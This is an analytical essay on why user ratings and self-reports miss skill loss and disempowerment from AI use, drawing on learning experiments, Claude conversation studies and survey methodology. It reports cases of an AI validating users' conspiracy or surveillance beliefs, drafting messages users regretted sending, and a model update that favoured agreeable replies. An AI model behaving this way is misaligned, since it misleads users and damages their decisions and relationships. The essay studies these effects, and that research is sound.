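The school students who used the ordinary chatbot felt they had learned as much as their classmates, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Those who used the hint version believed they had done significantly better, but their exam scores matched those of students without AI.

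Students at Middlebury made the opposite error. The AI group learned more, but when students rated their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10 before the first test, the two groups' ratings had risen by almost the same amount, with a difference of 0.02 points. The AI group also enjoyed the task 13% more. The cover-letter writers likewise reported learning about as much with AI as without it. People gave much the same answer about their learning whether AI had helped them or set them back, so a company could not have used enjoyment or a general question about learning to tell which had happened.

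Self-reports still carry some information. In the second cover-letter experiment, people who had practiced with AI correctly reported learning more than people who had searched Google for examples and tips. The actual difference was 0.46 standard deviations, and the reported difference was 0.28. But the AI group didn't notice its smaller advantage over people who had worked with professional editors.

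A more specific question may also help. After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked students how many questions they had answered correctly and how many they would have in the other group. Students who had been allowed AI put its benefit at 3.8 percentage points, close to the measured 5.1, while students who had gone without it put the benefit at 25.2 points. Using the tool and then taking a test seems to have made the average guess fairly accurate, but individual students could still have guessed far too high or too low.

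Surveys of working developers can't provide this check because they don't include a comparable test. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 71% of developers were satisfied or very satisfied with AI coding tools, and 61.3% said they relied on them more than when they started. At least 32% were therefore both satisfied and more reliant (71 + 61.3 − 100). But greater reliance isn't a reported loss, since a developer may rely on a tool more because it has improved, and may be no worse at working without it.

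*The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) comes closer to recording both answers. Many developers valued expanding their skills faster with AI, while 94 were concerned about overreliance, 88 about gaps in their knowledge and 87 about poor problem-solving skills. These are concerns about what AI use might do, so some of these developers may not have lost any skills.

Questions about people in general provide even weaker evidence. In October 2025, Lira and colleagues worked with the polling company Gallup to survey 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28. Seventy-nine percent agreed that AI makes people lazier, and 62% that it makes people learn less. Respondents can believe this of other people but not of themselves, so their answers don't measure how dependent they feel. The same caution applies to worries about cognitive decline in large interview studies.

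### Four combinations of reported and measured loss

People sometimes foresee the loss. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes chess students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked. They learned less than students who couldn't, and the difference was still there weeks after training ended. In follow-up interviews, students said they understood that overusing the help would hurt their learning, but they asked for it anyway when a position was difficult.

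| | A test shows a loss | A test shows no loss |
|---|---|---|
| **People report a loss** | Chess students with AI help on demand learned less and said they knew that overusing it was bad for their learning | A developer fears that their problem-solving is slipping but does as well as ever on an unaided task (invented example) |
| **People report no loss** | School students with an ordinary chatbot felt they had learned as much as their classmates but did worse on the exam | Cover-letter writers who practiced with AI reported learning about as much as those who practiced alone, and wrote better letters |

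None of the experiments clearly shows users reporting a loss that a test failed to confirm. The closest evidence comes from 150 outsiders who looked at the design of the first cover-letter experiment. Nearly two thirds wrongly predicted that people would learn more by practicing alone than with AI, but they were judging other people's learning. If users believe the same about themselves, a company that acted only on reported losses could withdraw help that was teaching them something.

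The three real examples describe groups, and individuals within each group may belong elsewhere in the table. Most people who use AI can't be placed in it yet, because nobody has tested them. A user who reports no loss and has never tried the task alone may have lost a lot of skill or none.

### Adding a task without AI

Users can report a skill loss on a feedback form only if they notice it, so a company needs to give them an occasional task without AI to find the losses they don't notice. For example, a coding tool could offer users a small bug to fix by themselves every few months, and a writing tool could ask them for a paragraph. Developers could use the same tasks to check how a newly trained model affects users' skills.

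A short task provides very little information about one person's skill. With three fraction problems, the smallest possible change in a score is 33 percentage points. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the scores of people who used AI for answers fell by an average of 11 points from pretest to final test, but individual scores in the group without AI also rose and fell a great deal (a standard deviation of 35 points). A company that used such results to tell users they were losing their skills would alarm many of them for no reason.

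Groups are easier to study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.20 standard deviations, a company would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390 people per group.

That is a small number for a popular product. But the company has to assign users to the groups at random, because letting them choose would repeat the problem with the hint users. It could give some users hints first and others full answers, as in the school experiment. Repeated tests of the same users would show whether they were getting worse, but not whether they would have learned more with a different kind of help.

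People also have to do the task unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Few users would let a writing app check recordings of their screens, so a company would probably have to rely on volunteers with no reason to cheat, who may not be typical users.

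The tasks would need to continue for a long time. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes students in China whose homework scores rose by 18% within six months of first using AI, while their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear. The students chose when to start using AI, so those who started may already have been heading for worse results. They also reported the start date themselves. If the effect is real, a check in the first few weeks would miss much of it.

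Having people do a task without AI might also improve their own reports of skill loss. The AI group in Shen and Tamkin's study recognized that they had learned less, but only after a quiz had exposed the gaps in their knowledge. Asking a random half of the participants before the quiz and the other half after it would show whether the quiz helped them recognize this. If it did, the best time to ask users about a lost skill would be just after they had tried to use it unaided.

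## Ratings and interviews from people using AI assistants

People who have just used an AI tool are often wrong about whether they learned anything, and the Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues examined suggest that people similarly fail to notice their own false beliefs. The strength of that comparison depends on how Sharma and colleagues sorted the conversations.

The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly looked for the potential for these distortions. They counted a distortion as actual only if the transcript contained signs of it.

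| Type | What gave a conversation the potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude validates a questionable belief or doesn't challenge a misperception | The user adopts the belief or acts on it |
| Value judgments | The user regularly lets Claude decide what is right or wrong | The user regrets or resents having gone along with Claude's verdict |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over significant decisions or asks what to do | The user sends a message that Claude wrote, then regrets it |

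Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed conversations with nothing relevant in them, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe." Over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level, except on conversations the human rated "severe."

Severe cases are rare. Of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort beliefs, which was the most common type of severe potential. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations (about 720), and signs of a distorted action in 0.018% (about 270). The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

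### Costs that users notice

The half-million rated conversations are a separate sample, from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the potential distortion was of beliefs, value judgments or actions. Where a distortion had actually happened, the share was above average for false beliefs but well below average for value judgments and actions.

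Summaries of similar conversations in the December sample suggest why. Users who came to believe in conspiracies or secret surveillance thanked Claude with remarks such as "you've opened my eyes." Some canceled subscriptions or ended relationships because of these beliefs, and most still held them when the conversation ended. As far as they could tell, Claude had helped them, so a thumbs-up would have been sincere.

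Users who sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives were more likely to discover a problem, because the other person reacted. Some were rejected or ended up in a worse quarrel, and told Claude "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Yet users who rely on Claude for such messages commonly accept the drafts with a word like "perfect." A user who did both approved a draft and later felt they had lost their own voice by using it. A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down can record only one of these reactions, and the analysis doesn't separate ratings given before the regret from those given afterward. A delayed rating, given after the message was sent, could record the second reaction too.

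People may notice a loss to themselves and still rate the output well. In the essay experiment, heavy users noticed that the text was not in their voice, but their satisfaction didn't visibly fall. Nothing bad happened to them because of the essay, whereas the users with regrets had often damaged a relationship. Their low ratings may therefore reflect the bad outcome more than the lost voice. If a message sounds nothing like its sender but gets a warm reply, the sender might well still give it a thumbs-up.

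The result for value judgments is also less solid than the result for actions. Sharma and colleagues found no actual distortion of value judgments in the 1.5 million ordinary conversations, so the true rate is very likely below about 1 in 500,000. At that rate, half a million rated conversations should contain about one case at most, which is too few to compare ratings. Either the low rating for this group comes from very few conversations, or the people who rate conversations differ greatly from ordinary users.

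### Who clicks the thumb

Most users never rate anything, and the ones who do may not be typical. Suppose 1,000 people have an ordinary conversation and another 1,000 have one in which Claude takes their side in a family dispute. In each group, 800 are pleased and 200 are not. If 1% of the pleased users and 2% of the displeased users rate the ordinary conversation, it gets 8 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, or 67% positive. If gratitude makes pleased users in the second group twice as likely to rate, that conversation gets 16 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, or 80% positive. The ratings differ by 13 percentage points, although the same share of people liked each conversation.

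Conversation length could have a similar effect. Many of the worrying conversations ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges. People who dislike an assistant's manner tend to leave early, so most of those still there after a hundred exchanges like it.

Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subjects, so the subject of a conversation is unlikely to explain the whole difference in ratings. Subject could matter because personal conversations have far more potential for distortion than software development, where users might give a thumbs-down whenever the code fails. Even within a subject, conversations can still differ in length and in how grateful the user feels.

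The kinds of conversations people rate may also change over time. The share of rated conversations with potential for distortion rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, users have fewer plain failures to complain about, so emotional conversations make up more of the ones they rate. They can't tell how much of the increase comes from this shift, from new models, or from people becoming more comfortable confiding in Claude.

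The ratings also can't show whether users would have preferred a different reply. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to Claude's verdict on their marriage might have liked a more careful reply better, but they never saw one.

### What a reward model prefers

Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, to compare different replies to the same message. The model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies.

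The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a distorting reply, for example by ending with a request to confirm a doubtful claim. They kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a model they had told to be as validating and decisive as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and an AI grader judged whether each reply supported the distortion.

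The test is called best-of-N. Researchers take N replies, let the preference model choose the one with the highest score, and see how often the winner has the property they care about. A larger N puts more pressure on the replies to suit the preference model. If a share p of all replies support distortion, and the N replies are independent, the chance that the winner does is

p^N if the model avoids such replies whenever it can,

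1 − (1 − p)^N if it picks them whenever it can, and

p if it doesn't care.

With p = 0.5 and N = 8, these come to 0.4%, 99.6% and 50%. The researchers included two artificial preference models that behaved in the first two ways. With the standard model, the share of distorting replies stayed close to where it started as N grew.

That is better than rewarding distortion, but training against these scores wouldn't remove distorting replies. The flat average could also hide strong preferences that cancel out, for example if the model scored distorting replies higher on half the prompts and lower on the other half.

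Errors by the grader also make any effect look smaller. If it mislabeled 20% of the replies in each category, a true change of 10 percentage points would look like a change of 6. Sharma and colleagues found that the grader sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference. It also gave different labels to replies with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best."

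Their examples show how hard these replies are to judge. In one, it is one in the afternoon, and a user who hasn't eaten and has a report due at five asks Claude to "just decide for me." One reply tells them to stop, eat, take ten minutes and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The grader marked the first reply as supporting disempowerment. The preference model gave it 0.838 and the other reply −0.139. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap means people would choose the first reply about 73% of the time.

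Many people in that situation would want the first reply, and it is hard to see what they would lose by following it. The label records a risk that an outside grader sees in the reply, not a loss that anyone reported or measured. A company that penalized every reply with this label would sometimes refuse people the help they asked for.

The standard preference model's neutrality doesn't contradict the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because users rated whole conversations, and different people had different conversations, while the model compared replies to the same prompt. Still, training directly on these ratings would be riskier than using the preference model. OpenAI partly did this for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew. It later said that the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback can favor more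 agreeable replies. The Claude ratings are consistent with both points, since users marked down the conversations they regretted but not those in which Claude had agreed with a false belief.

### What professionals said about AI at work

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't record the reason for the rating, so Anthropic also asked people directly. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes interviews of 10 to 15 minutes that a version of Claude conducted with 1,250 professionals. Of these, 1,000 were from the general workforce, 125 from creative occupations and 125 from science.

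In the general group, 86% said in a survey that AI saves them time, and 65% were satisfied with its role in their work. In the interviews, 55% expressed anxiety about AI's impact on their future. Anthropic doesn't report how many people were both satisfied and anxious, but if both figures cover all 1,000 people, the share is between 20% (65 + 55 − 100) and 55%.

Even the 20% doesn't measure divergence, because these people were satisfied with AI's role in general, not with a particular output, and were anxious about what might happen to their work later. One interpreter was preparing to leave the profession because they expected AI to replace most interpreters, which is a serious worry but one they would have even if they had never used AI.

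A quarter of the anxious professionals, or about one in seven of the general group, set limits on their AI use. One educator, for example, always wrote their own lesson plans.

The creative professionals come closer to reporting a loss from their own use. Among them, 97% said AI saved them time and 68% said it improved the quality of their work. All 125 wanted to remain in control of what they made, yet many described moments when the AI had taken over. An artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician said "I hate to admit it" before conceding that a plugin had most of the control. The musician evidently minded, but the artist may have considered 40% a fair share for the time saved. Wanting control doesn't show that the artist felt a loss, because people can give up some of one thing they want to get another.

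A gamebook writer, by contrast, said the AI rarely drove the creative decisions and called the collaboration an illusion. Anthropic doesn't report how many people lost control, so "many" could mean a third of the group or nearly all of it.

People may also misjudge how much they hand over. The professionals described 65% of their AI use as working together with the AI and 35% as having it do the task. When Anthropic classified Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. The gap may have other causes, because the two samples contained different people, who may have used different tools, and some users rework the AI's output after the chat ends. But if misjudgment explains part of the gap, some people will not report a loss of control in interviews because they haven't noticed it.

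### Benefits and harms in 80,508 interviews

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) reports on interviews that Claude conducted with 80,508 of its users over one week in December 2025. They came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. Claude asked them what they wanted from AI, whether AI had ever taken a step toward it, and how AI might develop in ways contrary to their values. Eighty-one percent said AI had taken a step toward what they wanted.

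Anthropic paired five benefits with five competing harms and separated people who had seen the benefit or harm firsthand from people who only expected it.

| Benefit | Seen | Expected | Matching harm | Seen | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 30% | 3% | Cognitive atrophy | 8% | 9% |
| Better decisions | 19% | 3% | Unreliability | 29% | 8% |
| Emotional support | 13% | 3% | Emotional dependence | 5% | 7% |
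| Saving time | 37% | 13% | Illusory productivity | 17% | 1% |
| Economic gains | 19% | 9% | Economic displacement | 4% | 14% |

The harms people had seen most often were unreliable answers and time savings that vanished, for instance because they had to check the AI's work. Those problems become obvious during ordinary use. People were more likely to fear losing their ability to think, becoming dependent, or losing work to AI than to have seen these things happen. Such harms take longer to develop and are harder to detect, so they aren't necessarily less common just because fewer people had seen them.

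Cognitive atrophy is closest to the skill loss that the experiments tested. A heavy user in the United States reported struggling to put ideas into words and said "I don't think as much as I used to." An Israeli lawyer who saved time by using AI to review contracts only wondered whether they were losing the ability to read by themselves. A survey that counted both as "concerned about skills" would not separate the reported loss from the fear of one.

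The 8% who had seen cognitive atrophy include people who had seen it in someone else. The figure was 24% among teachers and 16% among students, and Anthropic presumes the teachers were describing their students. Only 4% of tradespeople reported atrophy, though 45% had experienced learning benefits. Anthropic suggests people may gain most when they choose to learn, while students under pressure to hand something in may use AI as a shortcut. That would fit the experiments in which the reason for learning seemed to matter, but tradespeople may also have fewer occasions to notice atrophy.

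### Both sides in one person

These interviews do better than the survey of professionals in one respect, because Anthropic looked at whether the same person mentioned both sides of a pair. The link was strongest for emotional support and dependence. Sixteen percent of people raised the benefit, 12% raised the harm, and 22% raised at least one of them. The share who raised both is therefore about

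16 + 12 − 22 = 6%,

or roughly 4,800 people. If the two were unrelated, the expected share would be 0.16 × 0.12 ≈ 2%, so both came up in the same interview about three times as often as chance would predict. Put another way, about 38% of the people who valued emotional support also mentioned dependence, compared with about 7% of everyone else. Most people who valued the support didn't raise the harm at all.

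The link was even stronger for experienced harms alone. *What do you want from AI?*, an essay in the newsletter Hybrid Horizons, reports from the study's appendix that people had experienced both emotional support and dependence 4.69 times as often as chance would predict. Since 5% of all respondents had experienced dependence, this implies that about 23% of those who had experienced support (4.69 × 5%), or 3% of everyone interviewed, had experienced both. One graduate student had begun telling Claude things they couldn't tell their partner and compared it to "an emotional affair."

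Across the five pairs, the essay reports an average correlation of 0.20 between benefits and harms that people had experienced, and 0.07 between those they only expected. (A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means that people always mention both or neither.) The essay concludes that people discover the harms of a helpful tool by using it rather than predicting them. That may be true, but each person gave only one interview. People who use AI for many hours a week have more chances to experience both the benefit and the harm, even if nobody's opinion changes. Interviewing the same people over time would test this better.

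The questions may also have produced some of the link. People first described their ideal AI and then had to name developments contrary to that ideal, which encourages them to name the downside of whatever they had just praised. Anthropic acknowledges this but argues that it can't be the whole explanation, because if it were, the link would be about equally strong in every pair. The two sides came up together between 1.6 and 3.0 times as often as expected by chance, depending on the pair.

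This argument is weaker than it looks, because common topics can't produce high ratios. Half of all respondents mentioned saving time, so even if everyone who mentioned illusory productivity had also mentioned saving time, the ratio would have been only 1 / 0.5 = 2. For emotional support, which 16% mentioned, it could have reached 1 / 0.16 ≈ 6. The ratios would therefore differ between pairs even if the interview influenced all of them equally. The correlations are better evidence, because the economic pair had a correlation of 0.16, compared with an average of 0.25, even though the same questions preceded it.

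The interviews show that many people will describe a benefit and a related drawback within a few minutes if the interviewer asks about both. But none of this shows how many people approved a particular output and reported a loss from it, because a person could value AI for emotional support in general and dislike half of what it writes to them.

### A company studying its own users

Anthropic sells the product these people were discussing and chose the questions and categories. All 80,508 were active Claude users, so the study missed anyone who had given up on AI because of what they lost by using it. In a separate Anthropic survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI. Using AI may reduce the worry, or worried people may avoid AI, but in either case a study of users alone would understate how common the worry is.

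The professionals in the earlier study came from crowdwork platforms and knew that an AI was interviewing them about AI. They may have been more polite about AI, or more candid, than they would have been with a human interviewer. Almost 98% rated their satisfaction with the conversation at 5 or higher out of 7.

Claude also coded the answers in both studies. In the larger one, it decided whether each person had mentioned a harm and whether they were speaking from experience. *Compacting*, a newsletter post about the study, quotes Anthropic's description of these classifiers as "hand-validated", so people did check some of the results, but they could still have missed a consistent error. If Claude tended to read "I worry I'm getting lazy" as an experience when the speaker meant a fear, the 8% figure for atrophy would be too high, and more interviews would not correct it.

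Other researchers can check the smaller study, because Anthropic released all 1,250 transcripts with the participants' consent. They could have people or another company's model recode the interviews and count how many creative professionals both praised the quality of their work and described losing control of it. The ratings are much harder to check. Anthropic ran a pilot that let outside researchers, including the AI evaluator METR, study Claude conversations. It gave up any say over their findings except on accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that could help people misuse its models. But the researchers received only aggregated results, and the conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers. Under those terms, an outsider could repeat the comparison of ratings but couldn't read a conversation to see whether the user had come to believe something false.

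## Writing questions that record satisfaction and loss separately

An interviewer can ask about a benefit and a drawback, then follow up on both. A company that wants both answers about a particular output has to get them from a few short questions, which users answer while busy with something else. With so few questions, a small change to the form can hide a loss or make one appear where there is none.

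### The text, the process or oneself

"How satisfied are you?" could refer to the edited email, the few minutes spent with the chatbot, or the writer's own part in the work. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, describe four steps in answering such a question: people work out what it is about, recall relevant beliefs and feelings, turn them into a judgment, and fit that judgment to the available answers. If two users interpret the question differently at the first step, later analysis of their answers cannot reveal the difference.

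The form should therefore name what the person is rating. Approval, as defined earlier, always concerns the output, but a loss can concern any of the three.

| What people rate | Example of a loss question |
|---|---|
| The text | How much of your own way of writing, if any, did the edit remove? |
| The process | How many decisions, if any, did the AI make that you wanted to make yourself? |
| Oneself | How much harder, if at all, is it for you to write such an email without AI than it was a year ago? |

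People can describe a bad experience and still give a good rating, even when the question names what they are rating. Health researchers met this problem in patient surveys, which repeatedly found that nearly all patients were satisfied. In *The meaning of patient satisfaction*, Williams, Coyle and Healy (1998) interviewed users of mental health services at length and compared what they said with their answers to a standard questionnaire, the CSQ 18B. Many who had answered "satisfied" described a variety of bad experiences in the interviews. Patients marked the service down only if they thought it had a duty to do better and was to blame for failing. Someone who waited weeks for an appointment might reason that the staff were overworked and still rate the service well.

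The same thing happens in ordinary hospital care. Of 2,249 patients who returned a questionnaire after a stay in one of five Scottish hospitals, almost 90% said they were satisfied, but many also reported problems when they went through a detailed list.

Users of a chatbot may well reason as these patients did. A writer may think a grammar tool's job is to correct their grammar, not to preserve their voice, or may blame themselves for a lazy request. Their high rating is then a sincere judgment that the tool did its job. They can answer a question about what happened, such as whether the edit changed their meaning, without blaming anyone. But that question can't replace the rating, because a patient who ticks "noisy ward" may still be right to call the care excellent.

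### One scale or two

To save space, a form could ask for a single mark on a scale from "bad for me" to "good for me." But people might choose the midpoint either because they feel little or because they feel strongly both ways. Priester and Petty (1996), in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, give the example of Hamlet, who both longs for death and fears it, and whose "neutral" mark would leave out most of his attitude.

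The usual remedy is a pair of single-direction items, each rated from none to a great deal. People rate how much good the edit did on one and how much harm it did on the other. Researchers often tell people to ignore the bad side when rating the good side, and vice versa.

Thompson, Zanna and Griffin proposed a formula in 1995 that turns the two answers into a score for ambivalence, meaning mixed feelings about the same thing. If P is the positive rating and N the negative one,

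ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The formula takes the average strength of the two reactions and subtracts the gap between them, since a person is less torn when one reaction is stronger than the other. The table applies the formula to ratings from 0 to 4 and assumes that people asked for a single rating would give the difference between their good and bad ratings.

| Good (P) | Bad (N) | Single mark, −4 to 4 | Ambivalence |
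|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The first three people all mark the midpoint. The last two matter more for feedback on AI, because both look mildly pleased on the single scale. One got a very useful edit but had a moderate loss, and the other got a slightly useful edit and had no loss. A developer improving the tool would respond differently to each.

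The score is only a rough guide to how torn people feel. Priester and Petty report that it correlated at 0.40 with the ambivalence people said they felt, so it accounts for about 16% of the variation (0.40²). Three other formulas did no better, at 0.37, 0.32 and 0.21. Someone can rate both sides highly and feel no conflict, perhaps because they settled the matter long ago, so a separate question is needed to find out whether they have accepted the loss.

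Priester and Petty's experiments suggest that the first few opposing reactions add the most to felt conflict and later ones add progressively less. If that carries over to AI edits, the step from "no loss" to "a slight loss" marks a bigger change in how a person feels than the step from "a lot" to "a great deal", so a company shouldn't merge the bottom two answers to simplify a chart.

It also shouldn't store the ambivalence score in place of the two ratings. The formula gives the same result for P = 4 and N = 2 as for P = 2 and N = 4, although the first person is happy with the edit on balance and the second is not. When P is at least as large as N, as is usual for a popular product, the formula simplifies to (3N − P)/2, so a change in the negative rating moves the score three times as much as the same change in the positive one. *Ambivalence versus Valence*, a methods paper that tested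 the alternatives on 286 American and 126 Chinese participants, objects to such scores for a similar reason and recommends analyzing the positive and negative ratings separately. The two ratings are more useful than any score computed from them, both as training data and for counting people.

Using overall satisfaction as P can understate mixed feelings, because many people have already taken the loss into account when they say how satisfied they are. A writer who would rate the good at 4 and the bad at 4 may report satisfaction of 2, and the formula then gives (2 + 4)/2 − 2 = 1 instead of 4. Overall satisfaction is the right measure of approval, but a form meant to detect mixed feelings also has to ask about the benefit.

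### Numbers and labels on the scale

A single-direction scale should be numbered from zero up. *Judgment in a Social Context* (Schwarz, 1993) discusses an experiment in which German adults rated how successful they had been in life on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful." When the numbers ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose the midpoint or lower. When they ran from −5 to 5, 13% did. People apparently took 0 to mean little success and −5 to mean outright failure, although both scales had the same end labels. A loss scale that ran from −2 to 2 would likewise suggest that the low end meant a gain.

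More answer options tend to make a question more reliable, up to a point. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from surveys that interviewed the same people three times. Questions were generally more reliable when they had more options and when more of the options were labeled with words.

Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, tested how well a small group's answers predict a larger group's. They asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then converted the answers to five-point and two-point scales. A trained statistical model matched simple averaging with 54% fewer people on the 11-point scale and 44% fewer on the five-point scale, but had almost no advantage on the two-point scale. Five points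 captured most of the gain, at least for a company that has the data to train such a model. Nobody answered on the shorter scales, so the result doesn't show whether people find five options easier to use than eleven, but a phone screen has room for five labeled options, not eleven.

### Agreement and low effort

Many questionnaires present a statement and ask whether people agree, as the money-essay experiment did for voice. Some people tend to agree with any statement, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less thought. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. It is a particular problem when counting people who approve and also report a loss.

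Suppose 10% of users agree with everything, and 40% of the rest really feel that the edited email no longer sounds like them. With the statement "The email no longer sounds like me", the form records a loss for

10% + 0.9 × 40% = 46%.

With the opposite statement, "The email still sounds like me", people report a loss by disagreeing, and the form records a loss rate of 0.9 × 40% = 36%. The ten-point difference comes entirely from the wording.

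The effect on divergence is worse. If the same users are given the statements "I am satisfied with the email" and "The email no longer sounds like me," all the habitual agreers accept both, so measured divergence is at least 10% even if no satisfied user feels a loss. If both statements are favorable, the habitual agreers appear satisfied and free of loss, which hides any real divergence among them. Mixing favorable and unfavorable statements, a common precaution, evens out the average but still puts some individuals in the wrong category.

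The better remedy is to replace the agree-or-disagree statements with a direct question whose answers name an amount. For example, a survey could ask, "How much of your own way of writing, if any, did the edit remove?" and offer answers from "none" to "all of it."

Agreeing by habit is one of several shortcuts that the survey researcher Jon Krosnick grouped under the name "satisficing" in 1991. People who satisfice settle for an answer that will do. They may go through the four steps carelessly and take the first acceptable option, or skip recall and judgment altogether and choose the same answer for every question. Krosnick argued that this becomes more likely when a question is difficult, when the person finds such thinking hard, and when they have little reason to make the effort. Someone trying to send an email has very little reason to think carefully about a pop-up question.

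Pairs of single-direction items can make a bored user look highly ambivalent. If the two questions are in a grid and the user clicks the fourth of five columns in both rows without reading them, the form records P = 3 and N = 3, and the formula gives an ambivalence of 3 out of a possible 4. Showing the questions on separate screens, with differently worded answers, makes this less likely. The company can also list the answers from high to low for a random half of users. If many people are choosing by position, the two halves will give noticeably different results.

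Survey designers disagree about whether to offer "don't know." The option lets people without an opinion say so, but it also lets people who have one avoid the effort of answering. Alwin and Krosnick found that questions with the option were no more reliable than those without it. Users can generally tell whether they are satisfied with an email they have just read, so the form can leave the option out there. When the question is about a skill, "I can't tell" is often the most accurate answer, as the experiments with learners showed, and a form without it would collect guesses.

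### Questions that create the loss they ask about

The question "How much of your voice did the AI take from you?" implies that it took some. People generally assume that a question makes sense and that the person asking has a reason for it. Schwarz uses this to explain why people will even give opinions on issues that researchers have made up. A user who had never thought about voice may look for a loss because the form implies there is one, and then report it. Adding "if any" to the question and starting the scale with a clear "none" soften the suggestion but don't remove it.

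Asking an open question first can show which complaints people raise without a prompt. If someone answers "What, if anything, would you change about this email?" with "too stiff, not how I talk", the form didn't suggest that complaint. But open answers miss many losses, because people write only what comes to mind in a few seconds.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied 1,500 answers in which people from 75 countries described in their own words how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and every other value came up in fewer than a quarter. But the answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as what was at the top of people's minds, so people may still care about values they left out. The answers were also difficult to code. Two human coders reached an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.49,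 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The same answers show why a closed question shouldn't rely on one abstract word. Some people who asked for "truthfulness" wanted sources, others wanted expert opinion, and others wanted unpopular views. "Voice" is probably no clearer, because one writer may think of vocabulary, another of warmth, and a third of the opinions in the text. "Your own way of writing" is still vague, but it excludes the opinions, which a separate question can cover.

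A decoy question can help estimate how many reported losses come from suggestion or carelessness. Suppose the software has confirmed that the edit changed no names in the email. The form can include a question, worded like the others, about how many names the edit changed, if any. If 6% of users report a changed name and 30% report lost voice, most of the 30% probably isn't due to suggestion. If 25% report a changed name, the 30% is very weak evidence of lost voice. The comparison is imperfect because suggestion may affect answers about voice more than answers about names, which are easier to check.

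### Which question comes first

If the form asks about voice and then about overall satisfaction, the loss will be fresh in people's minds when they give the overall rating. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences* (1991), in which Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked 100 people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The two answers correlated at 0.67 when the relationship question came first and at 0.32 when it came second.

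The researchers also found that the effect could reverse. When an introduction told people that they would answer two questions, one about their relationship and one about life as a whole, the correlation fell to 0.18 even though the relationship question came first. People seem to have taken the second question to mean "apart from what you just told us", since people usually avoid repeating themselves in conversation. Users might react the same way to a form that announces "two questions about your email", and some would leave the loss out of their overall rating because they had already reported it or were about to.

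This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one attempt to repeat the study, from 2018, and records it as failed. Among 7,460 people, the correlation was 0.38 when the specific question came first and 0.44 when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original result. At most sites, people had already answered other questionnaires, which might have obscured the effect, but among the 470 people who answered this one first, the correlation was 0.41 in both orders. Replication Index, a blog that criticizes weak findings in psychology, cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi, which found that earlier questions had only small and inconsistent effects on ratings of life satisfaction.

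A designer therefore can't assume that question order matters, or predict the direction of its effect. Order could still matter more when people rate an email than when they rate their lives, because they may not notice that an edit removed a joke until a question prompts them, whereas most people don't need reminding of their partner. The sensible default is to ask about overall satisfaction first. This keeps the answer comparable with existing ratings, which people give without any mention of loss, and prevents the loss question from influencing it. However, people who have just said they are satisfied may play down a loss to seem consistent. Giving a random half of users the questions in the opposite order can show how large either effect is.

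### Who answers

Only the person who will use the output can answer the loss questions, but the few users who volunteer feedback may not be typical. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained any feedback. Much of that feedback was as vague as "The flow is not natural", which might be a complaint about lost voice or clumsy transitions.

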